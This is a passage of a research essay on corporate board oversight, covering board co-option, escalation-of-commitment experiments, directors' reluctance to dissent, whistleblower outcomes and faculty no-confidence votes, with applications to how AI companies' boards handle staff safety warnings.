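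Length of service offers another innocent explanation. Directors who have watched a chief executive for ten years should react less to one bad year than directors who have watched for two, and co-option is usually higher by then. Coles and colleagues therefore tested only the part of co-option that the chief executive's time in office did not predict. The result held but was weaker, and it lost statistical significance when they also let other features of the board affect its response to performance. A measure of co-option that gave more weight to longer-serving directors held up better.

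### The 2002 listing rules

Co-option and leniency might also go together because some third factor causes both, and a rule change let Coles and colleagues test this. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced rules requiring most of a listed company's directors to be independent. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, which made many boards more co-opted because the new directors all joined under the sitting chief executive.

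Other reforms, including stricter rules for board committees, arrived at about the same time, so Coles and colleagues had to separate their effects from those of co-option. They estimated how strongly co-option was related to pay, dismissal and investment before and after 2002, both in companies that already met the new standard and in companies that did not. They used the change among companies that already complied to estimate the effect of the other reforms, then subtracted it from the relationship they found after 2002 in the companies that had to change.

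The effect on pay was strong, and larger than in the original analysis. The effect on dismissal was in the same direction and more than four times the original estimate, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Its margin of error includes both no effect and an effect nearly ten times the original. The results for investment were not significant.

The method also assumes that the other reforms affected both groups of companies equally. That is doubtful, because companies without a majority of independent directors probably had more to change in other ways too. The 2002 evidence therefore supports a causal effect on pay fairly well, but only weakly supports one on dismissal, which is closer to what dissenters care about.

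The co-option measure is also hard to apply to AI companies. It is based on when directors joined, which is a reasonable guide to who chose them at an ordinary listed company. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it was founded, so directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected count as co-opted, even though the trust exists partly to stop him from choosing them. Christiano counts as co-opted at OpenAI because he joined after Altman became chief executive, despite his public doubts about the company's approach to risk. At these two companies it is better to look directly at who can appoint and remove each director.

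### Do directors protect the chief executive they chose?

Coles and colleagues found that boards with more independent directors who were there before the chief executive reacted more strongly to bad performance and paid the chief executive less. The paper describes these directors as "the directors who hired the CEO". If reputational commitment were the main reason for leniency, they should instead be the most loyal.

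This result is awkward for the commitment explanation, but it does not refute it. Boards with a larger share of earlier independent directors generally have less co-option. The study therefore shows that earlier directors are stricter than later ones, but not that they are as strict as they would be if they had not chosen the chief executive. The data would look the same if making that choice left the earlier directors a little lenient and owing their seats to the chief executive made the later ones very lenient.

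Some directors who were already on the board when the chief executive was appointed may have preferred another candidate and felt vindicated when the winner struggled. A better test would compare directors who voted for the chief executive with equally long-serving directors who opposed the choice, or would look at boards that inherited a chief executive through a merger.

The commitment explanation also assumes that directors damage their reputations if they dismiss a chief executive they chose, as in a model by Dow (2013). *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2025) examines what happens to directors who force out a chief executive, using dismissals at large and medium-sized American companies between 2003 and 2017. The paper uses shareholder votes on re-electing these directors at other companies where they also sat on the board. Those shareholders had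 no direct reason to care about the bad results at the company that dismissed its chief executive.

Von Meyerinck and colleagues reported in a 2023 working paper that when a board dismissed its chief executive, the share of votes withheld from or cast against its directors rose by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The rise was about half as large as the one after a bankruptcy, and larger than the one after a restatement of accounts or a shareholder lawsuit. Directors who joined just after the dismissal did better in these votes, as did directors of companies that were equally likely to dismiss their chief executive but did not. The sudden death of a chief executive had no such effect.

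A difference of 1.2 points is far too small to unseat most directors. But directors who forced someone out were more likely to leave board work altogether, and those who stayed tended to end up on the boards of smaller, less prestigious companies. The researchers found no group of directors who gained from a dismissal.

Shareholders punished directors for dismissals that suggested poor oversight, for example when the board had monitored the chief executive badly or had no successor ready. They did not punish directors for having hired the person dismissed. Directors' reputational reason to avoid dismissals therefore seems to come more from how a dismissal reflects on their oversight than from the original appointment. Directors may still fear blame for the appointment, even if shareholders do not blame them for it.

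This pressure on directors works differently at the big AI companies. OpenAI's directors and the directors Anthropic's trust elects do not depend on outside shareholders for their seats. They may still care about their standing elsewhere, especially if they sit on other boards.

### How rarely boards dismiss anyone

Shareholders in the same study did not penalise directors for departures that looked voluntary. Boards therefore have a reason to arrange quiet exits, which makes dismissals hard to count. Older studies that relied on newspaper reports classed 16% or 17% of departures as forced. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* puts the share at about three in ten for 2017 to 2025, with a low of 18.7% in 2017 and a record high in 2024. exechange scores each departure by how much it looks like a dismissal, so its figures may be higher partly because this method classes more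 ambiguous departures as forced.

Even if three in ten departures are forced, a chief executive's chance of dismissal in any one year is low, because most stay for several years. In *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) modelled directors who gradually learn how able the chief executive is and can pay a cost to appoint a replacement. He then calculated how high that cost must seem to directors for dismissals in the model to be as rare as real ones.

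The average board behaved as if replacing the chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to entrenchment, meaning burdens that fall on directors but not shareholders, such as the unpleasantness of dismissing a friend. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Taylor's business school, put his average estimates at about $1 billion per dismissal for entrenchment and $300 million for direct costs such as severance pay. In the model, shareholder value would rise by 3% if directors ignored the cost of replacing a chief executive.

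Taylor's estimate of entrenchment depends on the rest of his model being right. If good replacements are scarcer than he assumed, or if boards secretly push out more executives than he could count, directors are less reluctant to dismiss executives than the estimate suggests. The estimate also can't be used to distinguish capture from commitment, because loyalty to a friend (capture) and fear of embarrassment (commitment) would both make dismissals rare.

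### When a lenient board is useful

A board that reacts strongly to bad results may dismiss a capable chief executive who was unlucky. Fisman (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, found evidence that boards can make better decisions about dismissal when shareholders have less power over them. A likely reason is that directors under pressure sometimes dismiss the chief executive to placate investors. This is mildly encouraging for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unusual structures shield some directors from shareholders, though this shielding does not protect them from the chief executive's influence.

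Leniency may also help companies to innovate. A chief executive who expects to lose the job after one failed project has good reason to avoid risky research. *The bright side of co-opted boards* (Nguyen, Vu and Yin, 2021), a study of 1,709 American companies from 1996 to 2009, found that one more co-opted director at a typical company was associated with 0.19 more patents a year. The relationship was fairly weak for co-opted directors as a whole, but robust for those who were officially independent.

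Coles and colleagues found these same directors to be lenient about bad performance. Nguyen and colleagues interpret that leniency as tolerance for failure, which gives managers the confidence to try difficult things. Coles and colleagues had already noticed preliminary signs that co-option went with higher company value where research and specialised skills mattered more.

Leaders of AI companies could reasonably use this argument, because their research is expensive and often fails. It is a good reason not to dismiss a chief executive over a failed training run, but a poor reason to ignore evidence that a model is dangerous to people outside the company. A board could tolerate research failures while giving a separate committee the final say over safety. Patent counts also don't measure whether the inventions were worth their cost.

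Later research is similarly mixed. Hasan and Miah reviewed 30 articles and found studies linking co-option to corporate misconduct and manipulated earnings, but also to more spending on research. The finding most relevant to internal warnings is that companies with co-opted audit committees misstated their accounts more often. Audit committees usually handle complaints about accounting, but the finding does not show that anyone had warned them. The review is a rough guide to the field, since at least one of its articles is about the political co-option of faith-based organisations, not company boards.

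*How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of companies from 2012 to 2022 and reports that co-opted directors still make up about half of American boards. Companies with more co-opted directors had more defences against hostile takeovers, after which senior executives often lose their jobs. This was true whether or not the directors were officially independent. The finding fits the idea that co-opted directors protect executives, but executives who expect a takeover bid might seek both friendly directors and stronger defences.

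### What happens in board meetings

Companies keep board minutes private, so researchers can rarely read them. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in all, and record what each person said.

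Management gave directors only one option on 99% of issues, and the directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5%. In most of these disagreements, the board rejected only part of what the chief executive wanted. The working paper's abstract gives the disagreement rate as 3.3%, but in the main text 3.3% is the share of decisions on which the directors did not all vote the same way.

These boards were sometimes active, asking for more information on 8% of issues and taking some initiative of their own on 8.1%. They did at least one of these things, or voted against the chief executive's wishes, in 63% of meetings but on only about 19% of individual issues. The figure for meetings is higher partly because each meeting covers several issues.

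Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned only a few hundred dollars per meeting, and the chief executive could not sit on the board. The chief executive was therefore much less likely to capture the board through appointments or pay than at an ordinary American company. The directors still nearly always agreed with the chief executive, which suggests that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of capture.

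One possible explanation is that the bargaining happens before the vote. Suppose executives draft 100 proposals and directors would reject 20 of them. If the chief executive sounds out the directors beforehand and drops 18 of those 20, the board votes on 82 proposals and rejects two, or 2.4%. This board has a great deal of influence, but a board with hardly any, which would approve almost anything, could have the same rejection rate.

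The minutes contain some evidence of such bargaining. Directors often disagreed during discussion, and those in the minority then voted with the majority. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found that larger boards opposed the chief executive more often, perhaps because many directors are harder to win over before a meeting. In their working paper, each additional director who attended raised the likelihood of disagreement with the chief executive by 20%. This suggests that larger boards are not always more timid, although voting against a budget is much easier than dismissing someone. The minutes do not record private conversations, so the researchers could not measure how much bargaining took place.

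Discussion does not always lead to a compromise, however. At two of the companies, directors thought the proposed annual budget was much too large. One board made the chief executive prepare a smaller budget. At the other, the chief executive told the directors that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved the original. The threat worked by turning a question about spending into one about whether the board still supported its leader. A chief executive could respond to a safety warning in the same way, and directors who want to examine the warning would do well to consider it separately from whether they support the chief executive.

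Other cases show how much the boards depended on management for information. Two companies asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans. One chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave a detailed breakdown, and the directors asked for more information and postponed their decision until the next meeting. This difference gives executives a reason to say less.

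At a third company, operating results became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors took many months to agree that they needed someone else. Some of them then told the chief executive, who found another job and left with the company's public thanks. Of the four chief executives who left or were leaving during the study, at least two did so under pressure that no outsider could have seen. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show why studies based on public announcements may undercount dismissals.

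Directors rejected all or part of management's proposals on 4.5% of issues about staff and benefits, compared with 1% of business issues. They may have felt more confident about judging a pay rise than a business plan. If so, boards will be especially slow to challenge executives about technical questions, such as whether an AI model was tested adequately. But the difference could also mean that executives prepared their business proposals more carefully.

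The Israeli companies were mostly state-owned, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. *Inside the Boardroom* (Bennett, Puri and Soto, 2024) uses software to classify the topics and tone of a larger collection, 3,822 sets of minutes from 32 small American banks that failed between 2009 and 2013. In normal times, each board lost a director about once every twenty years. In the last three years before failure, it lost one about every two years, usually an independent director.

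The boards began discussing government examinations of the bank more about five years before failure, but their discussion of capital, the bank's cushion against losses, rose sharply only in the last two years. The directors may have been responding to examiners before they fully recognised the danger, although examiners may simply have been asking for more of their time. All 32 banks failed, so the study cannot show whether boards that acted sooner saved similar banks. It does suggest that someone who waits until a crisis to approach an independent director may find that the director has already left.

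## Experiments and surveys on commitment and silence

Researchers cannot easily tell from company records whether choosing a leader makes directors defend that leader, because the directors who made the choice also differ from later arrivals in age, experience and other respects. In a laboratory, they can randomly assign who makes a choice and who inherits it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with students and imaginary money. To learn about directors' unspoken doubts, researchers rely mainly on confidential surveys.

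### Staw's experiment

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in 1976. His participants, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, read about a company whose profits had been shrinking for years. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to either its consumer or its industrial division.

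About half the participants played the executive who chose the division. They looked at ten years of sales and earnings, made their choice and wrote a short explanation of it. The others learned that a different executive had already chosen. The scenario then moved forward five years. Staw told some participants that the chosen division had recovered while the other had declined further, and told the rest the opposite. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

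In an experiment described in *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), participants whose own choice had turned out badly put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, back into it. Those whose choice had turned out well put in 46%, or about $9 million. Participants who had inherited a failing choice also gave it a little over $9 million, so people invested more only when they had made the choice themselves and it had gone badly. A board that appointed a chief executive and then hears alarming reports from staff is roughly in the position of the first group.

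The case had no right answer, however. Armstrong and colleagues point out that participants could not tell which division would earn more in future, and that a sensible person could have justified investing in either. A struggling division may need the money more. The experiment showed that participants who bore responsibility decided differently, but not that they decided worse. Similarly, a board that gives a chief executive more support after a bad year is not necessarily making a mistake.

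### Attempts to repeat it

Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. On average, the students put 54.1% of the new money into their original choice after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. They invested more after bad results, as Staw had found, in only two of the seven comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues also cite Singer and Singer, who had earlier repeated the condition in which Staw found the strongest effect. Their 96 participants reinvested 46%, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

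None of these participants had inherited somebody else's choice, so neither study could isolate the effect of responsibility. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), used a Polish translation of Staw's case and again compared people who had made the first choice with people who had inherited it. They also had 365 participants, after excluding people who had finished implausibly quickly or slowly. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, and having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. The paper describes the preference for successful projects as consistent with Staw's results, but Staw's participants had favoured the failing ones.

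Białek and colleagues left out the written explanation to test responsibility alone. That is reasonable for a psychology experiment, but it makes the test less like a board's decision. Boards usually announce a new chief executive with a statement praising their choice, and people who have put their reasons in writing may find it harder to abandon them.

Other evidence is more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans before collecting data, reports "partial support" for his findings. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists one failure and one mixed result. The record starts in 2021, so it omits the earlier failures. Białek and colleagues mention a study in which German participants escalated their commitment but Chinese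 participants did not.

Sleesman and co-authors reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and, according to Jackson and colleagues (2018), found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent money or time. But past spending is different from personal responsibility, because a newly appointed director can be reluctant to waste a billion dollars that somebody else spent. In that case, replacing the people who made the original decision would not help much.

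These studies suggest that responsibility increases commitment under some conditions, but not reliably enough to explain why boards back executives so often. They test self-persuasion better than concern for reputation, because a student dividing imaginary money has little reputation to lose, while a director who reverses a well-publicised appointment may have a good deal to lose. The failed replications therefore weaken the psychological version of the commitment explanation more than the reputational one.

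Armstrong and colleagues also cite studies in which escalation appeared after the first bad news but faded as more arrived. If boards behave the same way, a warning that fails once may succeed when staff repeat it with new evidence.

### When the decision maker changes

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) looked for escalation outside the laboratory by studying how 132 California banks treated bad loans over nine years. A bank sets money aside for loans it expects to lose and later writes off the ones it gives up on. Executives who approved a loan might be slow to do either, because doing so means admitting that they lent to the wrong borrower. The researchers found that after senior managers left, banks set aside more money for losses and wrote off more loans.

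This finding fits the commitment explanation, and it comes from decisions with real stakes. But new managers also have a selfish reason to recognise losses early, because their predecessors will get the blame and later results will look better by comparison. Pressure from an examiner, for example, may also lead a troubled bank both to replace its managers and to clean up its accounts. The study is therefore good evidence that newcomers act on bad news more readily, but weaker evidence about why they do.

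*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) was set in a working organisation and tested the advice that companies should separate the first decision from later ones. It found "conditional support" for that advice. Armstrong and colleagues cite it as a study that found no escalation, and say this may be because the participants were making a kind of decision they knew well. By that reasoning, experienced directors should be less prone to escalation than students when they discuss budgets, but perhaps not when they discuss whether an AI model is safe.

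A study by Schoorman (1988) comes closer to the relationship between a board and its chief executive, although it concerned clerical workers and their supervisors. Supervisors who had taken part in a decision to hire or promote someone, and had favoured it, later rated that person's performance more highly, while those who had disagreed with the decision gave lower ratings. Co-option cannot explain this difference, because the workers had not appointed their supervisors. The supervisors who were in favour may have been better judges of those people, but commitment would produce the same pattern. The lower ratings also suggest that a director who was outvoted on an appointment may be too ready to believe a complaint about the person appointed.

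At AI companies, overseers' commitment to particular decisions may matter more than their commitment to the leader. Anthropic's trustees did not choose Dario Amodei, who co-founded the company. But when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee allows a model's release and an employee then says the safety tests were inadequate, the committee has to judge its own decision as well as management's. The research gives some reason, though not a very strong one, to have someone else review such a complaint first.

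### Directors who hide their doubts

In the mid-1990s, a small public health group in Denver called PEERS was trying to legalise needle exchange. One outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. Mary Seawell, the vice president, was against it, but nobody objected, so she assumed the others agreed with him. The board spent months discussing how to carry out the plan. When Seawell finally spoke up, several others said they had been uncomfortable too. Holloway told this story in Stanford Social Innovation Review to illustrate pluralistic ignorance.

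For *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (2005), Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American public companies. They asked directors how concerned they were about the company's strategy and how far they thought fellow directors shared their concerns. The gap between the two answers measures pluralistic ignorance. When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how worried their colleagues were. This made them less likely to voice their own concerns, and the company was more likely to persist with its strategy.

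Silence reinforces itself, because each meeting at which nobody objects gives every worried director a little more reason to think the others are content. Westphal told Holloway that nobody wants to be the first to speak, "and so nobody speaks up".

Directors of a struggling company may exaggerate their private doubts in a survey like this, because it is flattering to say they had them all along. If they all did so, each would report a worry that the others had never heard about, and the researchers would find a gap even if the board had honestly agreed. The link between the gap and later strategy makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but does not rule it out. Also, sticking with a strategy after poor results is not always wrong.

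Westphal and Bednar found that directors misjudged each other most when they had few friends on the board and came from different backgrounds. This was surprising because people often blame silence on close-knit boards. Friendship between directors seems to make it easier to admit a doubt, although research on co-option suggests that friendship with the chief executive may make a director lenient. A rule that fills a board with independent directors who don't know the chief executive or each other could therefore reduce capture but increase silence.

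Anthropic's trustees, who include an economist and an astrophysicist, differ in background in the way Westphal and Bednar found risky. But there are only four trustees, so each can find out what the others think with a few phone calls.

### How many directors find dissent difficult

The accounting firm PwC surveys several hundred directors of American public companies each year. Castañón Moats, DeNicola and Malone, in *Behavioral Psychology Might Explain What's Holding Boards Back*, report that 43% of directors found it hard to disagree openly when an executive chaired their board, compared with 35% when the chair was not an executive. When the chief executive also chairs the board, a director who disagrees with management has to challenge the person running the meeting.

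The 35% may be the more striking figure, since more than a third of directors found dissent difficult even without an executive in the chair. The difference between the two groups is modest and could be partly chance. In PwC's 2020 survey, 36% of all directors said it was hard to dissent on at least one topic. If all three figures come from the same question, at most about a quarter of the respondents had an executive chair. PwC usually surveys roughly 700 people, and with a sample of that size the margin of error on the difference would then be as large as the difference. Boards with executive chairs may also differ in other ways that discourage dissent.

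Directors most often blamed the wish to stay on good terms with their colleagues. This need not contradict Westphal and Bednar's finding that friendship helps people to speak, because politeness is different from friendship, and people are often most careful around colleagues they hardly know. Private sessions can help directors to share doubts, but Castañón Moats and colleagues warn that directors sometimes save their concerns for these sessions, after managers have left, and that the lead director may never pass them on to the chief executive.

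In PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025), 24% of directors said they could make their board more effective by being more willing to speak up. More than half, 55%, thought at least one colleague should be replaced, and a quarter of those blamed personal relationships for the board's failure to act. Directors too polite to remove a colleague they consider inadequate will probably find it hard to confront a chief executive.

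PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors, 81% of whom said that their boards could challenge management on strategy more effectively. The same share said that fitting in with the board's culture was very important in a new director, while only 27% said this of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. A board that recruits this way is unlikely to end up with many directors who like to argue, although directors can fit in and still speak up.

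Executives make some similar admissions. In late 2025, PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 524 executives for *Board Effectiveness*. PwC's *C-suite perspectives* reports that nearly a third said management could be more open with the board about key risks and do more to follow up on its advice. This supports the information explanation, and the true share may well be higher, because few people like to admit that they withhold information from their overseers.

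All of these figures are self-reported by directors and executives. They show that many directors feel pressure to keep quiet, but not how often that pressure changes a decision. Some of the fear may be mistaken. Andrew and Nada Kakabadse, two professors of governance, argue in Board Agenda that directors tend to overestimate the consequences of speaking up, although they give no data. The research on directors' careers suggests that forcing out a chief executive does hurt a director's career, but raising a question in a meeting is a much smaller step.

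### How managers judge employees who challenge them

Most warnings reach a manager before they reach a director, and the board may later ask that manager about the employee who raised the concern. Burris (2012) studied how managers judge employees who make challenging suggestions, which aim to change how an organisation works, and supportive ones, which aim to preserve it. In a series of studies, managers rated employees who made challenging suggestions as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. They saw these employees as less loyal and more threatening, which helped to explain the lower ratings.

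Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) found in a field study that managers who doubted their own ability to do the job were less likely to ask employees for ideas, and that their employees spoke up less. Since the employees' silence could have caused the managers' doubts, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they made some participants feel less competent in a managerial role. Because they felt more defensive, these participants were less inclined to ask for ideas or use them, and gave a worse evaluation of an employee who had spoken up.

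The experiment gives good evidence about cause, but the participants were not running a real company. Real managers have more to lose, both from being challenged and from ignoring a good challenge. For a board, the findings are most useful as a warning about executives' assessments of dissenters. If executives call a dissenter a mediocre performer, directors should ask for ratings from before the person objected, because later ratings may partly reflect the objection.

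It is less clear how far these results apply to directors. An engineer's complaint is usually about management's decision, so directors have less reason to take it personally unless they approved that decision. But if people become defensive because they doubt their own competence, directors may do so on technical subjects. In PwC's 2026 survey, 71% of directors said that their board needed stronger AI skills. OpenAI's safety committee should be less prone to this than most, because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can judge technical claims themselves.

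### Telling silence from capture

A board can back an executive even if no director feels loyal to them. Suppose that six of eight directors have doubts about a launch, that each will speak only if at least three colleagues seem likely to agree, and that each expects only two to agree. Nobody speaks, and the launch goes ahead. If the chair first holds a secret ballot and announces that six directors have doubts, all six will speak.

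The same ballot should make little difference on a captured board, because the directors either have no doubts or would side with the executive anyway. On a board committed to its chief executive, the doubts should come mainly from people who took no part in the appointment. A ballot would also help the directors in Warther's model, who suspect that others agree with them but fear losing a vote. It therefore cannot distinguish that fear from pluralistic ignorance, but it can help distinguish both from capture.

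A director who wants to protect the chief executive may sometimes do better to disagree than to stay silent. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors from 2001 to 2007. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. The resulting poor performance could eventually make their dismissal more likely.

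Staff who write to a board usually cannot tell whether its directors are privately worried or the board is captured. If the directors are worried, one credible memo may be enough to start a discussion, much as Seawell's objection did in Denver. A captured board would probably send only a polite reply.

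## What happens after internal reports and votes of no confidence

A board loses something by ignoring its staff only if they know things it does not, and research on corporate fraud suggests they often do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how reported frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 19% of them, more than any other group. Industry regulators exposed 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, only 6%. These figures come from a draft. Dyck and colleagues reach the same broad conclusion in the 2009 version, which covers frauds from 1996 to 2004, and attribute the pattern partly to differences in access to information.

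The 19% is a share of exposed frauds, so it does not measure how often employees' warnings are correct. The figure would be the same if staff had raised forty false alarms for every fraud they uncovered. It also excludes frauds that stayed hidden and those that the company quietly stopped after an employee reported them internally. The study shows that employees know about serious wrongdoing that professional monitors miss, but directors cannot use it to judge how much to trust the next warning.

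Regulators also get more done with help from insiders. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Call, Martin and colleagues, compared enforcement cases with and without a whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives, and regulators began proceedings sooner. An earlier draft covered 1,133 companies that faced action between 1978 and 2012. About one in eight of them, 145, had at least one whistleblower complaint, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck, a law firm. Compliance Week reported that, in that draft, penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long when there was a whistleblower.

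The draft also found that whistleblowers lengthened the whole process by an average of ten months, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A case can take longer even if it opens earlier, because there is more to investigate.

Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for the number and type of violations, but these don't fully measure how bad a fraud was. Regulators had also decided to act in every case in the sample, so the study doesn't cover tips they ignored. Still, the results fit the information explanation fairly well.

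### What happened to the employees

In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify an employee whistleblower, the company allegedly fired the person, forced them out or significantly changed their duties, according to a passage from a draft of their paper quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consultancy. All of these employees had helped to expose a fraud, so being right evidently did not protect them.

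The 82% figure rests on the whistleblowers' own accounts and leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous. It also covers only warnings that ended in a public scandal, so it would miss an employee who reported some false invoices to a receptive manager who then dealt with them. It is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of raising an ordinary concern, but more useful to someone who plans to accuse senior executives of something serious.

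Dey's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* found that whistleblowers, especially junior ones, lose substantial income. Rewards offset some of this loss. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can expect a reward of about $140,000. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards increased detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. But an AI researcher with unvested shares may have far more to lose, and most warnings about AI safety don't involve fraud against the government.

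### Whether many complaints are a bad sign

Companies with more active internal reporting systems faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements, according to Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active when more employees used it, when reports contained more information and when management followed up more often (Ethical Systems, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*). In a summary of a 2018 draft, they concluded that a larger number of reports does not necessarily mean that a company has more problems. Directors often see internal complaints only as a number in a quarterly report, so they may read an increase as bad news even when problems have not increased.

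The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines and so benefits from this conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but a well-run company would probably have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits, even if the hotline did nothing. The measure also combines staff's willingness to report with managers' willingness to respond, so it cannot show which matters more. A company that advertised its hotline heavily and then ignored the calls might see no benefit.

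Lawsuits are also a narrow measure of harm. Most come from employees, customers or shareholders over things that have already happened, and an AI company could avoid them for years while exposing people outside it to serious risks.

### How many reports investigators confirm

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers the largest recent collection of internal reports, 2.37 million that 4,052 organisations, with about 77 million employees, received in 2025. A report counts as substantiated if investigators found it wholly or partly correct. The median organisation substantiated 44%, slightly below the record of 46% in 2024.

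This rate excludes reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If 30 of every 100 reports are closed for that reason and investigators confirm 44% of the other 70, they confirm about 31 of the original 100. Neither 44% nor 31% supports the idea that staff complaints are mostly noise, but a board should find out which calculation its compliance department uses.

NAVEX found that substantiation rates ranged from 8% to 83% between organisations, even after excluding the top and bottom tenths. Employees at different organisations are unlikely to differ that much in honesty, so part of the range probably reflects differences between investigators. Suppose that 60% of reports are true at each of two companies. At the first, investigators confirm 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. At the second, they confirm 40% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. The first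 company has a substantiation rate of 58% and the second a rate of 26%, although their staff are equally reliable. An executive at the second company could truthfully tell the board that about three-quarters of reports were unsubstantiated.

Reports of retaliation had the lowest substantiation rate of any category, at 16%. This may be partly because the employer usually investigates these reports, which accuse its own managers. But retaliation is also hard to prove, because an investigator must establish why a manager acted. An employee who expects to lose their job for other reasons may also file a complaint to delay the dismissal. In 2024 organisations in Europe substantiated 32% of retaliation reports, compared with 17% in North America, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. Different laws, investigators or kinds of complaint could each account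 for the gap.

Government has the same difficulty. The US Office of Special Counsel received 1,757 disclosures from federal whistleblowers in fiscal 2024, according to Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload*. When the office decides that a disclosure needs investigating, it refers it to a government agency, often the one the whistleblower has accused. The whistleblower can then comment on the agency's report, and the office sends the report and any comments to the president and Congress. In the armed forces, the Pentagon's inspector general must approve the result of every reprisal investigation. But GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the inspector general's system had no record of at least 22% of the investigations the services had run.

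Investigators confirmed 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. Investigators can question a named employee, but only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. People with weaker cases may also prefer to stay anonymous. Organisations took no action on 13.7% of confirmed reports.

These rates are all hard to apply to a dispute over AI safety. NAVEX sorts reports by subject, not by the rank of the accused, so its figures cannot show how complaints against chief executives fare. Many safety warnings are also forecasts. An investigator can find out whether somebody skipped a test, but not whether a 2% chance of disaster is too high, and the absence of a disaster does not prove the warning was wrong.

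### Votes of no confidence in university presidents

An individual report can stay private for months, but in a vote of no confidence, staff publicly ask overseers to choose between them and a leader. American universities have held hundreds of these votes. The professors are experts who see the president's work first-hand, and the trustees are part-time overseers who hold no shares and can dismiss the president. In these respects, a university is more like OpenAI's controlling charity than like an ordinary company. But many professors have tenure, which makes objecting safer, and they cannot easily move to a competitor as a group.

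Sean McKinniss, a consultant, maintains a public database of no-confidence votes that goes back three decades. About 51% of presidents who lose a vote leave within a year, according to a 2022 analysis cited in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The past month has seen a flurry of no-confidence votes*. The figure is based on 235 votes from 1989 to 2022, according to LetsGoDU's *Votes of no confidence failed or otherwise damage both the faculty* (2025). That count is probably incomplete, because Banner's *Voting 'No Confidence' in the University President* (2025) puts the total at more than 250 for a slightly shorter period.

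Smaller studies give similar results. *Power of the Faculty* (Nadler, Lu and Miller, 2017) found 57 votes in two years of news reports, and 32 of the leaders (56%) had left within six months. William Austin's research on community colleges from 2008 to 2017, summarised by Higher Ed Dive, found that 49% of presidents left.

The studies differ on how many of these leaders were forced out. Nadler and colleagues classed 21 of the 32 departures as involuntary (37% of all the leaders who faced a vote). Austin found that colleges had dismissed, or declined to renew, about 18% of those who left (about 9% of all who faced a vote). Some of the difference may be real, but trustees, like company directors, have good reason to present a dismissal as a resignation.

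The 51% departure rate is roughly three times what one might expect without a vote, since about 17% of presidents would leave in any given year if they served for six years on average. But the votes do not cause all of these departures. Professors mostly vote against presidents who are already in trouble over money, a scandal or a quarrel with the trustees, and many of those presidents would have left anyway. *Exploring involuntary presidential turnover in American higher education*, a study of 1,029 presidential terms, identified seven causes of forced departure. Loss of faculty confidence was only one of them, and others included financial controversies and rows over athletics.

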